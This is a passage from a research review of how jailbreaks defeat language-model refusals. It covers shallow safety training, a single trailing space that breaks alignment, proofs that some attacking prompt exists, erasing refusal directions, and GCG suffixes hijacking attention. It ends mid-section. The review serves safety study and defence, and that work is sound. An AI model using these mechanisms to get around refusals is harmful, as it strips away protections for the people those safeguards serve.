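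Mismatched generalization could explain a jailbreak in two ways. The model might fail to recognise a harmful request in an unfamiliar form, or it might recognise the harm and still not refuse. *How Alignment and Jailbreak Work* (2024) examined models' internal states under GCG and two other attacks. It concluded that the models probably still recognised the harm, using ethical concepts learned in pretraining, but that the attacks seemed to disturb the link between those concepts and refusal. None of the three attacks encodes the request, so Base64 may work differently.

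Shida, Imai and Kansa (2026) reasoned in *Generalization Limits of Reinforcement Learning Alignment* that a model might learn to resist several known techniques separately and still fail when an attacker combines them, because safety training can't include every combination. In the most direct recent test of this idea, they tried 70 harmful prompts in seven categories on gpt-oss-20b, an open model from OpenAI. One technique alone succeeded 14.3% of the time, and a combination of three succeeded 71.4% of the time.

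These percentages correspond to one of seven categories and five of seven, so they measure how many kinds of request the attack worked on. They show little about how often it worked within each kind. One pair of techniques also worked on five categories, so adding the third technique to that pair made no measurable difference.

Shida and colleagues read the result as support for mismatched generalization, but they also suggest that the combined tasks overload the model's reasoning about safety. If the cause is poor coverage in safety training, a simple but unfamiliar combination should work, whereas if the cause is overload, a demanding task should weaken refusals even when safety training has included it. The experiment didn't distinguish between these explanations. Competing objectives could also explain the result, since one of the techniques presents the request as educational, which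 the paper elsewhere lists as an example of competing objectives.

### Shallow safety training

Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024) argue in *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep* that safety training mainly changes the probabilities of the first few tokens of a reply. Once a reply has begun with something other than a refusal, the model continues much as it would have before safety training.

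An example with invented numbers shows how such a small change can make a model look safe. Suppose every reply to a [harmful request] begins with either an agreement or a refusal.

| Model and input | Chance of an agreeing opening | Chance of a harmful answer after agreeing | Chance of a harmful answer after refusing | Overall chance of a harmful answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before safety training, plain request | 70% | 90% | 1% | 63% |
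| After shallow training, plain request | 1% | 90% | 1% | 2% |
| After shallow training, with a suffix | 80% | 90% | 1% | 72% |
| After deeper training, with a suffix | 80% | 5% | 1% | 4% |

Each overall figure adds the probabilities of the two routes to a harmful answer. In the second row, for example, it is 0.01 × 0.9 + 0.99 × 0.01, or about 2%. Shallow training cuts the chance of a harmful answer from 63% to 2% without changing what happens after the opening, so a suffix that restores the agreeing opening also restores the harmful answer. This would explain why GCG is so effective when it targets an affirmative opening. Deeper training also lowers the chance of a harmful answer after the model has agreed, so changing the opening gains the attacker little.

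### Experiments on the first few tokens

Qi and colleagues tested how much the opening of a reply matters by giving 330 harmful requests to two pretrained models that had no safety training. Llama-2-7B produced harmful replies to 68.6% of the requests and Gemma-7B to 85.4%. When the researchers started each reply with the first words of an apologetic refusal and let the model continue, the rates fell to 2.1% and 1.0%. These models had already learned from ordinary text that an answer seldom follows a refusal, so safety training could achieve most of its effect just by making the refusal's first words likely.

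The next experiment looked at whether safety training had in fact taken this shortcut. The researchers fed the same harmful answers, token by token, to the safety-trained and the pretrained version of each model. At each position, they measured how far the two versions' predictions differed, using the Kullback–Leibler divergence:

D = Σ p(v) log [p(v)/q(v)]

The sum runs over every token v in the vocabulary, where p(v) is the probability that the safety-trained model gives v and q(v) is the probability that the pretrained model gives it. D is zero when the two distributions are identical. For both Llama-2 and Gemma, D was much higher over the first few tokens of the answer than over later ones.

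If the later tokens are nearly unprotected, a model should continue a harmful answer once the first few words are in place. Given the first five tokens of such an answer, Llama-2-Chat continued harmfully for 42.1% of requests. Given 40 tokens, it did so for 57.0%, not far below the pretrained model's 68.6% on requests with no answer tokens supplied.

Fine-tuning Llama-2-Chat on 100 harmful examples raised its rate of harmful replies from 1.5% to 88.9%. When researchers repeated the fine-tuning with a penalty that mainly stopped the first five tokens of its replies from changing, the rate reached only 4.6%. This suggests that much of the model's safety depends on the opening words of its replies.

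Qi and colleagues blame the training data. People who write example refusals have no reason to write one that starts by answering the request. In reinforcement learning, the model trains on its own replies, and once it nearly always opens with a refusal, it almost never produces the harmful openings it could learn to recover from. *When Autoregressive Consistency Hurts Safety Alignment* (2026) adds a reason that applies even to training on complete refusals. After the first words of a refusal, the rest is already easy to predict, so the model learns mostly from those first words.

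This explanation involves both of Wei and colleagues' hypotheses. Safety training left out half-written harmful answers, which is a case of mismatched generalization. The model continues them because pretraining favours consistent text, so objectives are also competing. The two hypotheses may often describe the same failure, in which safety training doesn't cover a situation and another objective determines what the model does.

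### Training a model to recover

To make safety training deeper, Qi and colleagues built examples in which a reply starts to answer a harmful request and then switches to a refusal. They continued training Llama-2-Chat on 256 sets of request, harmful answer and refusal. The refusal came immediately half the time, and otherwise after up to 100 tokens of the harmful answer. They mixed in ordinary instructions to keep the model useful.

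| Attack | ASR before | ASR after |
|---|---|---|
| First 5 tokens of a harmful answer supplied | 42.1% | 2.8% |
| First 40 tokens of a harmful answer supplied | 57.0% | 4.5% |
| GCG, the researchers' 330 requests | 36.5% | 18.4% |
| GCG, AdvBench requests | 65.6% | 19.0% |
| Varied sampling settings, the researchers' 330 requests | 54.9% | 11.3% |

The model's win rate on a test of general usefulness fell only from 51.8% to 49.5%. But the main results compare the retrained model with the original, which had received no extra training. Some of the improvement may therefore come from additional training on refusals, regardless of its depth.

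The results for GCG suggest that a suffix does more than change the opening. The retrained model almost always recovered when given the first five tokens of a harmful answer. If a suffix only supplied the opening, GCG should have succeeded about as rarely, but it worked on 18.4% of the same requests. A suffix remains in the model's input throughout the reply, so it could also affect later tokens. Alternatively, GCG's openings may differ from those the model had learned to recover from.

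### Later evidence on depth

Later research mostly accepts that ordinary safety training is shallow but qualifies the claim. *When Autoregressive Consistency Hurts Safety Alignment* argues that harmful text inserted at a random point in the reply can also lead the model to continue harmfully, even if the reply began safely. If so, protecting only the first few tokens would not be enough.

Other measurements show that the depth of safety training varies with the training method. *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026) measured how strongly training suppressed the tokens of unsafe replies at each position. Between positions 20 and 100, the average score was 3.3 for direct preference optimization, a standard method that trains on pairs of better and worse replies. It was 9.0 for a curriculum that introduced the training examples in stages. The standard method still suppressed unsafe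 tokens at these later positions, but less than the curriculum did.

In *ShallowDefend* (2026), the trained model assesses the request before deciding how to respond, and the effect of training is spread across that assessment instead of concentrated in the first few tokens. Such shallowness seems to result from particular training methods and not to be an unavoidable property of language models.

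*Any-Depth Alignment* (2025) inserted the marker that opens the assistant's turn partway through harmful replies and examined the model's activations at that point. The signal that the content was harmful became clearer the further the reply had gone. The model can apparently detect harm long after the opening, even when its next words don't reflect it. Qi and colleagues measured output token probabilities, so their results show where safety training changes what a model writes, not where the model can detect harm.

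### The effect of a single character

Appended text that has no meaning is the hardest case for these hypotheses. During a different experiment, Lin, Brown and colleagues accidentally left an extra space at the end of Vicuna's input and found that the model began to answer harmful requests (*Single Character Perturbations Break LLM Alignment*, 2024). They then tested the space on more models, with 100 requests from AdvBench.

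| Model | Harmful replies without the space | With the space |
|---|---|---|
| Vicuna-7B | 3% | 100% |
| Guanaco-7B | 36% | 100% |
| ChatGLM-6B | 8% | 62% |
| Mistral-7B | 21% | 58% |
| Falcon-7B | 73% | 84% |
| MPT-7B | 15% | 21% |
| Llama-3-8B | 0% | 3% |
| Llama-2-7B | 0% | 0% |

The space goes after the marker that opens the assistant's turn, where a user of an ordinary chatbot can't type, so Lin and colleagues present it as a way to study models, not as a practical attack. They counted any reply without a refusal phrase as harmful, which was right for 74 of the 80 replies they checked by hand. The effect was large on four of the eight models.

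Their explanation starts with tokenization. In English text, tokenizers usually merge a space with the word next to it, so a space on its own is a rare token. The researchers processed 10,000 samples of web text and found that the token after a lone space was most often a number. Many of the models began replies with a number when the space was added, and none did without it. A number at the start of a reply tends to begin a list, which is a natural format for instructions but an unusual one for a refusal.

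Of the competing objectives, producing plausible text can explain the result, because pretraining has taught the model what usually follows a lone space, but obeying instructions can't, because the space contains no instruction. Mismatched generalization also applies, since developers train each model on a fixed template and the extra space makes the input slightly different from anything in its safety training.

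Colons and ellipses had little effect on most models, although any extra character should stop a model refusing if an unfamiliar template were enough to do so. The character's usual role in pretraining text therefore seems to matter, which favours the explanation from plausible continuation. Falcon is a partial exception, because nearly any extra character made it answer, but it already answered 73% of the requests without one.

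Llama-2 begins every reply with a space, and Lin and colleagues suspected that this protected it from the attack. They fine-tuned two copies of Vicuna on the same 1,000 general instruction examples, adding a space in front of the samples for one copy. The attack then worked on 23% of requests to that copy and 99% of requests to the other. Training on the unfamiliar case therefore made the attack much less effective, as mismatched generalization predicts. But the examples were general instructions, so the training may have broken the association between a space and a list without teaching the model anything new about harm. Other punctuation could still make the protected copy answer.

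Both hypotheses are needed to explain this case. Pretraining explains why the model tends towards a list, and the gap in safety training explains why nothing corrects this. Shallow safety training explains why changing one token can be enough. The case also shows that a jailbreak can work without an affirmative opening. A GCG search for the best single token never found one as effective as the space, possibly because it targeted replies that begin "Sure, here is".

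### The argument that some prompt will always work

Wei and colleagues thought that better training might close the gaps they had found. In *Fundamental Limitations of Alignment in Large Language Models*, Wolf, Avnery and colleagues (2023) argue that better training can't close all of them. They claim that if training makes a behaviour rare but does not remove it, some prompt will bring it back.

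They describe a model as a mixture of an ill-behaved part, P₋, and a well-behaved part, P₊:

P = αP₋ + (1 − α)P₊

Here α is the ill-behaved part's share before the model has seen any prompt. A prompt changes the shares in the way that evidence changes the odds between two suspects. If the prompt is text s, the odds that the model continues as the ill-behaved part are

α/(1 − α) × P₋(s)/P₊(s)

Text that P₋ is much more likely to produce than P₊ therefore raises the odds. Suppose that each sentence multiplies them by e^β. If α is one in a million and β is 2, the chance that the model continues as the ill-behaved part is about 55% after seven sentences and 99.8% after ten. Making the behaviour a thousand times rarer would cost the attacker only three or four more sentences. In general, Wolf and colleagues prove that a prompt of this many sentences is enough:

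(1/β)(log 1/α + log 1/ε + log 4)

A smaller ε means the behaviour must be closer to that of the ill-behaved part. The prompt length depends on the logarithm of α, so suppressing a behaviour further gives little protection.

The mixture formula itself assumes little, because any probability distribution can be split into parts. The stronger assumptions are that the ill-behaved part keeps behaving badly whatever the prompt, and that it stays distinguishable from the well-behaved part however long the prompt becomes. A model that grew more likely to refuse as a prompt became more plainly harmful might not satisfy these assumptions. Training on recovery examples is meant to have a similar effect, though nobody has shown that it makes the theorem inapplicable.

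Another objection is that an attacker can't write the prompt the proof describes, because its sentences come from the ill-behaved part, which nobody can extract from a real model. In reply, Wolf and colleagues built a substitute by fine-tuning a copy of Llama 2 13B chat to be disagreeable. They fed sentences from the copy to the original, which turned disagreeable after about three, roughly matching the theory's estimate. Adding a prompt that encouraged good behaviour delayed the change by about one sentence. But the experiment tests the mechanism on an easier case, because a model can pick up an unpleasant tone from unpleasant text without becoming willing to answer dangerous requests.

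The theorem also leaves developers some defences. Wolf and colleagues accept that limiting prompt length could in principle protect a well-trained model. They show that choosing the best of n replies adds only (log n)/β sentences to the prompt an attacker needs. But that result assumes the system must return one of the replies, so it doesn't cover a separate filter that can block them all.

Su, Kempe and Ullrich (2024), in *Mission Impossible*, reach a similar conclusion with a formal model closer to how jailbreaks work. They divide a prompt into a concept (the harmful subject) and a query (the way of asking about it), and let the attacker change only the query. They assume that the concept determines which answers are possible and that harmful answers remain possible after safety training. Under these and some further assumptions, they prove that jailbreaks exist.

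The proofs depend heavily on the assumption that harmful answers remain possible. The repeated sampling of Llama 2-7B by Nguyen and colleagues supports this assumption, but it is less clear whether it holds for the best-defended models of 2026. The proofs also concern whether a successful prompt exists, so they don't predict that a search will find one or explain why a particular suffix works. Even if jailbreaks can't be ruled out, they may still become much harder to find. Su and colleagues themselves propose a change to reinforcement learning from human feedback, and report that it made models safer on AdvBench and HarmBench without reducing their scores on a general test.

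## What a suffix changes inside the model

Training can explain why refusals are fragile, but not how a particular string of tokens prevents a refusal. To study this, researchers run an open model on the same request with and without a suffix and compare the numbers the model computes before it starts to reply. In the models they have examined, successful suffixes weaken an internal signal that leads to refusal. Researchers are less sure what that signal represents, how a suffix weakens it, and whether other jailbreaks work the same way.

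### Layers, activations and attention

A model converts each token into a vector (a list of numbers) and passes the vectors through a stack of layers. Each layer adds two outputs to a token's vector, one from attention, which brings in information from other tokens, and one from a small network that processes each token's vector separately. The running total at a given layer is the token's activation. After the last layer, the model uses the final token's activation to compute a probability for each possible next token.

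Each layer contains several attention heads. For a given token, a head assigns a weight to that token and to every earlier one, and the weights add up to 1. The head then multiplies a transformed version of each token's vector by that token's weight and adds up the results. Because the total weight is fixed, more weight on one part of the prompt leaves less for the rest. Suppose a head puts 0.7 of its weight on the request and 0.3 on other text. If an added suffix gets 0.6 of the weight and the remaining 0.4 is split in the same proportions as before, the request's share falls to 0.7 × 0.4, or 0.28.

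Attention heads give no weight to later tokens, so a suffix can't change the activations of the request tokens before it. It can only affect activations at later positions, starting with the template tokens that close the user's turn and open the assistant's.

Those template tokens contribute a good deal to refusal. When Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025) removed them from harmful prompts in *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, the refusal rate fell from 96.0% to 58.9% for Llama-3-8B, from 100% to 85.3% for Llama-2-7B, and from 98.0% to 81.3% for Qwen2-7B. The unfamiliar format may account for part of the drop. All three models still refused most of the requests without these tokens.

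### The refusal direction

The main tool for studying refusal inside a model comes from Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*. They ran each model on 128 harmful and 128 harmless instructions and recorded the activations at the template tokens. For each layer and template token, they averaged the activations for each set and subtracted the harmless average from the harmful one:

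r = μ(harmful) − μ(harmless)

This gave one candidate vector for every combination of layer and token. The researchers tested the candidates on separate instructions and took the refusal direction from the one that best controlled refusal while changing the model's other behaviour as little as possible.

Real activations have thousands of dimensions, but two are enough to show the calculation. Suppose the average activation is (5, 3) for harmful instructions and (2, −1) for harmless ones. The difference is (3, 4), which has a length of 5, so the refusal direction is (3, 4)/5, or (0.6, 0.8). Multiplying an activation's coordinates by the matching coordinates of the refusal direction and adding the results gives how much of the activation lies along that direction. Dividing this sum by the activation's length gives the cosine similarity, which is 1 if the two point the same way and 0 if they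 are at right angles.

| Activation | Coordinates | Amount along the refusal direction | Cosine similarity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average of harmful instructions | (5, 3) | 5.4 | 0.93 |
| Average of harmless instructions | (2, −1) | 0.4 | 0.18 |
| One [harmful request] | (4, 2) | 4.0 | 0.89 |
| The same request with a suffix | (3, −1) | 1.0 | 0.32 |

Erasing the refusal direction from an activation means subtracting the activation's component along that direction. For the plain request, this gives (4, 2) − 4.0 × (0.6, 0.8) = (1.6, −1.2), which has no component left along the refusal direction. The component at right angles to that direction stays the same.

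Arditi and colleagues erased the direction at every layer and token in 13 open chat models with 1.8 to 72 billion parameters. The models then refused far fewer of 100 harmful instructions. Adding the direction made the models refuse harmless instructions. For example, when asked for three health benefits of yoga, Gemma-7B replied that such information could be dangerous. Because both interventions changed the models' behaviour, the direction influences refusal and doesn't just correlate with it.

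This direction isn't always the only thing that produces refusals. With it erased, Llama-2-7B answered 79.9% of the harmful requests in the HarmBench benchmark when it had no system prompt, but only 22.6% with its default one. Qwen-7B answered between 74% and 80% either way. Llama-2's default system prompt contains explicit safety guidelines, but further tests suggest that its content doesn't fully explain the gap.

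Later work also suggests that one direction may not be enough. According to *Fast Multi-dimensional Refusal Subspaces via RFM-AGOP* (2026), erasing a single direction suppressed refusal in the smaller Qwen3 models but not in those with 8 billion parameters or more. Size alone can't explain this, because erasing a single direction worked on an older Qwen model with 72 billion parameters. The newer models can reason at length before they answer, which may give them other ways to reach a refusal. *Minionese* (2026) cites a 2025 study by Wollschläger and others that found families of directions, any of which can control refusal. A suffix that lowers the activation along one of these directions might leave others unchanged.

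### One suffix on one small model

Arditi and colleagues tested how an adversarial suffix affects the refusal direction, using a single suffix that worked on Qwen 1.8B Chat, the smallest of their 13 models. They chose 128 harmful instructions that the model refused and ran each one three times: on its own, with the adversarial suffix, and with a new random suffix of the same length. The random suffixes controlled for the effect of appending any text. As a baseline, they also ran 128 harmless instructions that the model answered.

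They then measured the cosine similarity between the refusal direction and the activation of the last token before the reply. The similarity was high for the harmful instructions and stayed high with random suffixes. The adversarial suffix lowered it to about the level of the harmless instructions.

To find where the drop came from, the researchers measured how much each attention head added along the refusal direction and selected the eight that added most on harmful instructions. These heads normally put much of their attention on the request. With the adversarial suffix, they shifted attention from the request to the suffix and added much less along the refusal direction. The random suffixes did not produce a comparable drop. They control for the fact that heads selected for high values on one set of prompts can be expected to score lower on others.

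The drop in activation along the refusal direction is limited evidence of how a suffix works, because if that direction controls refusal, almost any successful jailbreak should cause the same drop. Zhao and colleagues similarly argue that, for jailbreaks in general, an activation resembling those of harmless prompts may only reflect that the model is about to answer. The shift in attention is more specific evidence, because a suffix could in principle have left the heads' attention weights unchanged and cancelled the refusal signal elsewhere.

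The experiment also tested only one suffix on one model, which Arditi and colleagues acknowledge doesn't provide a comprehensive explanation. Using 128 instructions makes the estimate for this suffix more precise but doesn't show that another suffix would behave the same way, even on the same model. This suffix worked on many different requests, so weaker ones may have different effects. Random strings are also a limited control because they weren't optimised. Failed suffixes from the same search would be a better comparison, because they would help separate the effects of a successful suffix from those of optimisation in general.

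### Attention hijacking

In a later and much larger study, *Universal Jailbreak Suffixes Are Strong Attention Hijackers*, Ben-Tov, Geva and Sharif (2025) ran GCG 1,200 times on Gemma-2-2B. They paired the suffixes with 741 harmful instructions, which gave nearly 900,000 prompts, and scored the replies with a classifier from StrongREJECT. They defined a suffix's universality as the share of the instructions on which it succeeded. Although each GCG run had used only one request, most suffixes worked on more than 2% of the instructions, and the best worked on 20% to 60%.

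To explain these differences, the researchers measured how much the suffix contributes to what attention adds at the last template token. Attention weights alone could mislead, because a token with a large weight but a short vector adds little. They therefore used the contributions themselves. If y is everything that attention adds at one layer and c is the part that comes from the suffix, the suffix's dominance score is

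D = (c · y)/(y · y)

where the dot means multiplying matching coordinates and adding the results. Suppose attention adds (4, 0) in total, of which (3, 1) comes from the suffix, (0.4, −1) from the request and (0.6, 0) from everything else. The scores are then 0.75, 0.10 and 0.15. They always add up to 1, so a suffix that gains dominance takes it from the rest of the prompt.

Ben-Tov and colleagues use "hijacking" to mean that one part of the prompt contributes far more than the others. They compared GCG suffixes with random strings, irrelevant facts, formatting instructions, harmless instructions about how to begin the response, and a handwritten jailbreak. Across the upper half of the layers, the GCG suffixes contributed more than 1.5 times as much as the other types. In one example, the request's contribution started to fade in the early layers, well before the suffix became dominant in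 the later ones.

Dominance was also linked to universality. Across 350 suffixes, the rank correlation between the two was 0.55 at layer 20 (95% confidence interval 0.47 to 0.62). The researchers compared every layer, and this value was among the highest. Choosing a layer this way could have inflated the correlation, but they found similar values on 20 instructions they had not used to choose it. The most universal suffixes were all strong hijackers. However, a correlation of 0.55 accounts for only about 30% of the variation in rank, so suffixes with similar dominance could differ considerably in how many requests they worked on.

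The trend also held when Ben-Tov and colleagues looked only at prompts the model had refused. A suffix that works on many requests draws attention strongly even on those where it fails, so strong hijacking is not just a by-product of a successful jailbreak.

Correlations can't show that the suffix works through the template tokens, so the researchers also changed the model's computation directly.

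| Intervention | Prompts | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Stop the template tokens from receiving information from the suffix | 1,000 successful jailbreaks | The jailbreaks consistently failed |
| The same, with an affirmative opening already supplied | Successful jailbreaks | For most suffixes, over 60% failed |
| Copy what attention adds at the template tokens from a successful prompt into a failed one with the same request | 300 pairs | Most of the failed prompts succeeded |
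| Cut the strongest 1% of contributions from the user's text to the template tokens to a tenth | 1,500 prompts for each model | Success fell from 60% to 9% on Gemma-2, 16% on Qwen2.5 and 24% on Llama-3.1 |

The first three results are good evidence about the route by which the suffix affects the reply. Blocking its direct influence on the reply's tokens only occasionally stopped the jailbreak. The second result also shows that the suffix does more than supply an affirmative opening, which fits the earlier finding that GCG still worked fairly often on a model trained to recover from such openings. Also copying attention's output at a few reply tokens raised the success rate only slightly, as expected from the account of shallow safety training.

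These three results are weaker evidence on whether the suffix has to dominate. If the template tokens can't receive anything from the suffix, the model is left with something close to the plain request at that point and refuses it, whether the suffix's influence had been overwhelming or subtle. The fourth intervention tests strength more directly, because it weakens the strongest contributions without removing them. It reduced scores on two tests of general usefulness by at most 2.2 percentage points, so it did not disable the model. But it weakened whatever was strongest in the user's text, including parts of the request, and on every model some jailbreaks still worked.

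Ben-Tov and colleagues did most of their analysis on one model with 2 billion parameters, with further checks on Qwen2.5-1.5B and Llama-3.1-8B. They measured how much the suffix adds but not which directions it changes, and they leave open how their results connect to earlier work on directions. Arditi's team measured both the refusal direction and attention, but only for a single suffix.

### Recognising harm without refusing

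Arditi and colleagues warn that the direction they found might represent "harm" or "danger" instead of refusal. If so, a suffix that suppresses it would make the model represent a dangerous request as harmless. If the direction does represent refusal, the model could still represent the request as dangerous but answer anyway.

Zhao and colleagues tried to separate harmfulness from refusal. They compared activations at the last token of the user's instruction with those at the last template token, using harmful instructions that a model had answered and harmless ones that it had refused. The activations mostly grouped by whether the content was harmful at the end of the instruction, and by whether the model went on to refuse at the end of the template. Differences between average activations gave a harmfulness direction at the first position and a refusal direction at the second. On Llama-2,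 the cosine similarity between the two directions was only about 0.1.

Adding either direction to harmless instructions could make a model refuse, so refusals alone couldn't show that the two differed. The researchers therefore followed each instruction with a question that the model had to answer with "Certainly" if the instruction could cause harm and "No" if it couldn't, the reverse of its usual replies to such instructions. For harmless instructions, Qwen2 normally answered "No". Adding the harmfulness direction changed many of these answers to "Certainly", while adding the refusal direction generally left them at "No". For harmful instructions, subtracting the harmfulness direction produced "No", but subtracting the refusal direction did not. This suggests that the harmfulness direction affects the model's assessment of the request, while the refusal direction affects whether its reply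 takes the form of a refusal.

The team then used the two directions to compare jailbreaks. GCG suffixes and handwritten templates generally lowered the refusal signal, but the harmfulness signal sometimes stayed high. Persuasive rewordings sometimes lowered the harmfulness signal too. A detector based only on the harmfulness signal correctly flagged many more of the successful suffix attacks than of the persuasive ones.

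| Model | Suffix attacks flagged | Persuasive rewordings flagged | Handwritten templates flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | 100% | 41.6% | 100% |
| Llama-3-8B | 91.0% | 65.0% | 100% |
| Qwen2-7B | 100% | 75.0% | 53.5% |

This fits the attention results. A suffix can't change the activations at the request's tokens because it comes after them, so any information about harm there is still available. If the heads that would carry this information to the template tokens give most of their weight to the suffix, the model can clearly represent the harm and still not refuse. Each step has some support, but Zhao's team did not measure attention and Ben-Tov's did not measure harmfulness, so none of these studies has traced all the steps in one model.

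Further evidence comes from sparse autoencoders, which are small networks trained to rewrite an activation as a sum of a few features from a large set. People can often interpret a feature from the text that activates it most. In *Understanding Refusal in Language Models with Sparse Autoencoders*, Yeo, Prakash and colleagues (2025) searched for features that influence refusal in Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3.1-8B. Some, which they called refusal features, appeared in all seven categories of harm they examined, and suppressing these often made the models comply. They called the rest harm features, which were specific to topics such as violence or drugs.

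The harm features seem to drive the refusal features. Suppressing the harm features reduced refusal-feature activity by 48% on Gemma and 51% on Llama, while suppressing a random set of features 100 times larger reduced it by only 5% and 19%. Yeo and colleagues then had GPT-4o rewrite harmful requests that were disguised as harmless ones in plain words. The table shows how much lower each kind of activity was in the disguised version than in the plain one.

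| | Gemma, refusal features | Gemma, harm features | Llama, refusal features | Llama, harm features |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Disguises that worked | 73% | 49% | 40% | 10% |
| Disguises that failed | 18% | 30% | 10% | 5% |

On Llama, refusal features dropped sharply and harm features dropped slightly, which matches Zhao's account. On Gemma, both dropped substantially, so the separation between them is less clear. However, these results are for disguised requests, and a suffix doesn't change the request's wording.

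Yeo and colleagues also tested suffixes. They found GCG ineffective on both Gemma and Llama, so they used readable suffixes that presented the request as fiction or satire. (Ben-Tov's team did find working GCG suffixes for both models, so the failure may reflect how each team ran the search.) The readable suffixes reduced refusal-feature activity by 72% on Gemma and 35% on Llama. Readable text can therefore weaken the refusal signal, but this doesn't establish that gibberish acts on the same features. The evidence also isn't fully independent of Arditi's, because Yeo and colleagues searched only among features that resembled the refusal direction.

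### Removing heads and diverting them

If a few attention heads produce refusals, removing them should make the model comply. Srivastava and Panda (2026), in *Attention Is Where You Attack*, tested this on three models. They ranked heads by how much attention they gave the system prompt while the model was replying, then removed up to 20 of the highest-ranked. This eliminated at most one of each model's 39 to 50 refusals.

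The researchers also optimised text to divert attention from the system prompt in the layers that contained these heads. Mistral-7B then stopped refusing 72 of 200 harmful requests and Llama-3-8B stopped refusing 60, but Gemma-2-9B stopped refusing only two. Srivastava and Panda conclude that refusal depends on where the heads direct their attention rather than on the individual heads themselves. In their view, the rest of the model can compensate for a missing head but can't detect when a working head passes on the wrong information.

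That is plausible, but the added text changes every later activation, not just the attention of 20 heads, so it could have prevented refusals in some other way. Researchers could test this by diverting the attention of the same heads directly, with no added text. On Gemma, attention to the system prompt in the targeted layers fell by an average of 45.8%, but the model still refused almost everything. The researchers think this is because Gemma's high-ranking heads are spread over more layers. They also identified refusals by matching phrases, so some of the apparent successes may have been useless replies.

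The result doesn't contradict Arditi's finding about eight heads in Qwen, because the two studies selected heads by different criteria. Arditi's team chose the heads that add the most along the refusal direction, and those heads normally attend to the request. Srivastava and Panda chose heads that attend to the system prompt. A head could score high on one measure and low on the other. Arditi's team also did not report removing their eight heads. Still, the removal test is a useful warning that a head's activity during refusals doesn't show that the model needs it to refuse.

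### Whether different jailbreaks share a mechanism

Since persuasion and suffixes affect the harmfulness signal differently, one explanation may not cover all jailbreaks. Kirch, Weisser and colleagues (2024) tested this in *What Features in Prompts Jailbreak LLMs?* with 10,800 attempts, made by applying 35 attack methods to 300 harmful requests. They trained small classifiers, called probes, to predict from the activation of the prompt's last token whether a jailbreak would succeed. A linear probe separates successes from failures along a single direction, while a nonlinear one can use more complicated patterns.

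When the training data included every attack method, the best probes were right more than 80% of the time on three of five models and at least 70% on the other two. Guessing would have been right half the time. Kirch and colleagues then left one method at a time out of the training data and tested the probes on it. Accuracy mostly fell below 70% and was often worse than guessing, except on a Mistral model without safety fine-tuning. They conclude that different jailbreaks exploit different features of the prompt.

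Another possible reason the probes failed on unfamiliar methods is that they may have learned to recognise which method produced a prompt. Success rates varied greatly between methods. On Llama-3.1-8B, the median method worked on 4% of requests and the best on 40%, so a probe could predict success fairly well from the method alone. Such a probe would fail on an unfamiliar method even if all the methods worked in the same way inside the model. Comparing successes and failures within each method would remove this shortcut.

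Kirch and colleagues also used the probes to alter activations, pushing them towards what each probe associated with success or failure. Nonlinear probes changed the models' behaviour more than linear ones, both towards complying and towards refusing, which suggests that a single direction misses part of what influences compliance. This is compatible with Arditi's finding that erasing one direction can stop refusals. A model might need that direction to refuse, while many different features of a prompt determine how strongly it appears. Kirch and colleagues note that a universal feature could exist that their probes could not find.

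Measurements on a specially trained model also suggest that attacks work in different ways. *Fail-Closed Alignment for Large Language Models* (2026) describes a version of Llama-3-8B trained to have five refusal directions instead of one. GCG lowered all five by 10–15%. PAIR and AutoDAN, which produce readable prompts, lowered two of the directions by 53–58% and the other three by 25–45%. The training was meant to stop attacks from suppressing every direction at once, so ordinary models may respond differently. Still, if all jailbreaks worked the same way, they should have affected the five directions in similar proportions.

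### Whether the text must come last

The hijacking account seems to imply that the end of the message is a special position, because a suffix there sits right beside the template tokens. Tests by Carlini's team also support that position, since ARCA nearly always failed on LLaMA when its tokens came before the question. But ARCA was a weaker search method than GCG and had a different goal.

GCG is not consistently more effective when the optimised text comes after the request rather than before it. In *Beyond Suffixes*, Eddoubi, Abdullahi and Hassan (2026) ran GCG on 100 requests from AdvBench, with the optimised text in either position.

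| Model | ASR, text before the request | ASR, text after the request |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-7B | 10% | 11% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 60% | 45% |
| Mistral-7B | 71% | 94% |
| Llama-2-7B | 35% | 40% |
| Vicuna-7B | 83% | 91% |

Placing the text after the request worked better on four of the five models, though the gap was large only on Mistral. On Qwen2.5, placing it before the request worked clearly better. Position also affected transfer between models. Suffixes optimised on Llama-2 worked on 24% of requests to Vicuna in their original position, and on 73% when Eddoubi and colleagues counted success in either position. The second figure allows two attempts per request, but an ordinary second attempt would probably not add 49 percentage points.

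When suffixes succeeded on Llama-2, the later layers gave more attention to the optimised text. When text placed before the request succeeded, attention stayed mostly on the request in most layers. Eddoubi and colleagues conclude that the reported link between attention and success is incomplete. But they averaged the attention weights from the tokens of the target opening, while Ben-Tov's team measured contributions to the last template token.

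The difference may also arise because information flows only forward through the text. Text before the request can change the activations of the request's tokens, but a suffix can't. A head could then keep nearly all its weight on the request and still pick up altered information from it. If so, a suffix might weaken refusal by drawing attention away from the request, while earlier text might weaken it by changing what the model computes at the request itself. Measuring the harmfulness and refusal directions with text in each position would test this, and Eddoubi and colleagues suggest combining attention with refusal directions.

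Jeong, Jeong and colleagues (2026), in *SlotGCG*, also examined positions inside the request. In a small trial with 50 requests to Llama-2-7B, they ran a short search at every possible position and recorded the final loss. The end was not the best position for any request. This is weaker evidence against the end than it sounds, because only one of the many positions in each request can be best. If there were 15 equally good positions, the end would still have about a 3% chance of never coming first in 50 requests, and a higher chance with longer requests. The trial also ranked positions by loss, not by whether the model gave a harmful answer.

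Jeong and colleagues found that the loss tended to be lower at positions where the inserted text drew more attention from the template tokens. This extends part of the hijacking account beyond suffixes, since text elsewhere in the message can apparently draw that attention too. It also makes the results of Eddoubi's team harder to interpret, because in their successful attacks with text before the request, the template tokens might have attended strongly to that text even though the reply tokens did not.

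## Testing whether an explanation is causal

When a jailbreak works, a great deal changes inside the model at once, and much of it may have nothing to do with why the model answered. To show that one factor caused the jailbreak, researchers need evidence from four tests:

1. **Change.** The factor differs between attempts that succeed and attempts that fail.
2. **Reversal.** Undoing that difference, and nothing else, brings the refusal back.
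3. **Production.** Creating the difference alone, without the rest of the jailbreak, makes the model comply.
4. **Generality.** The results hold for requests, jailbreaks and models that played no part in finding the factor.

### The tests in a harmless example

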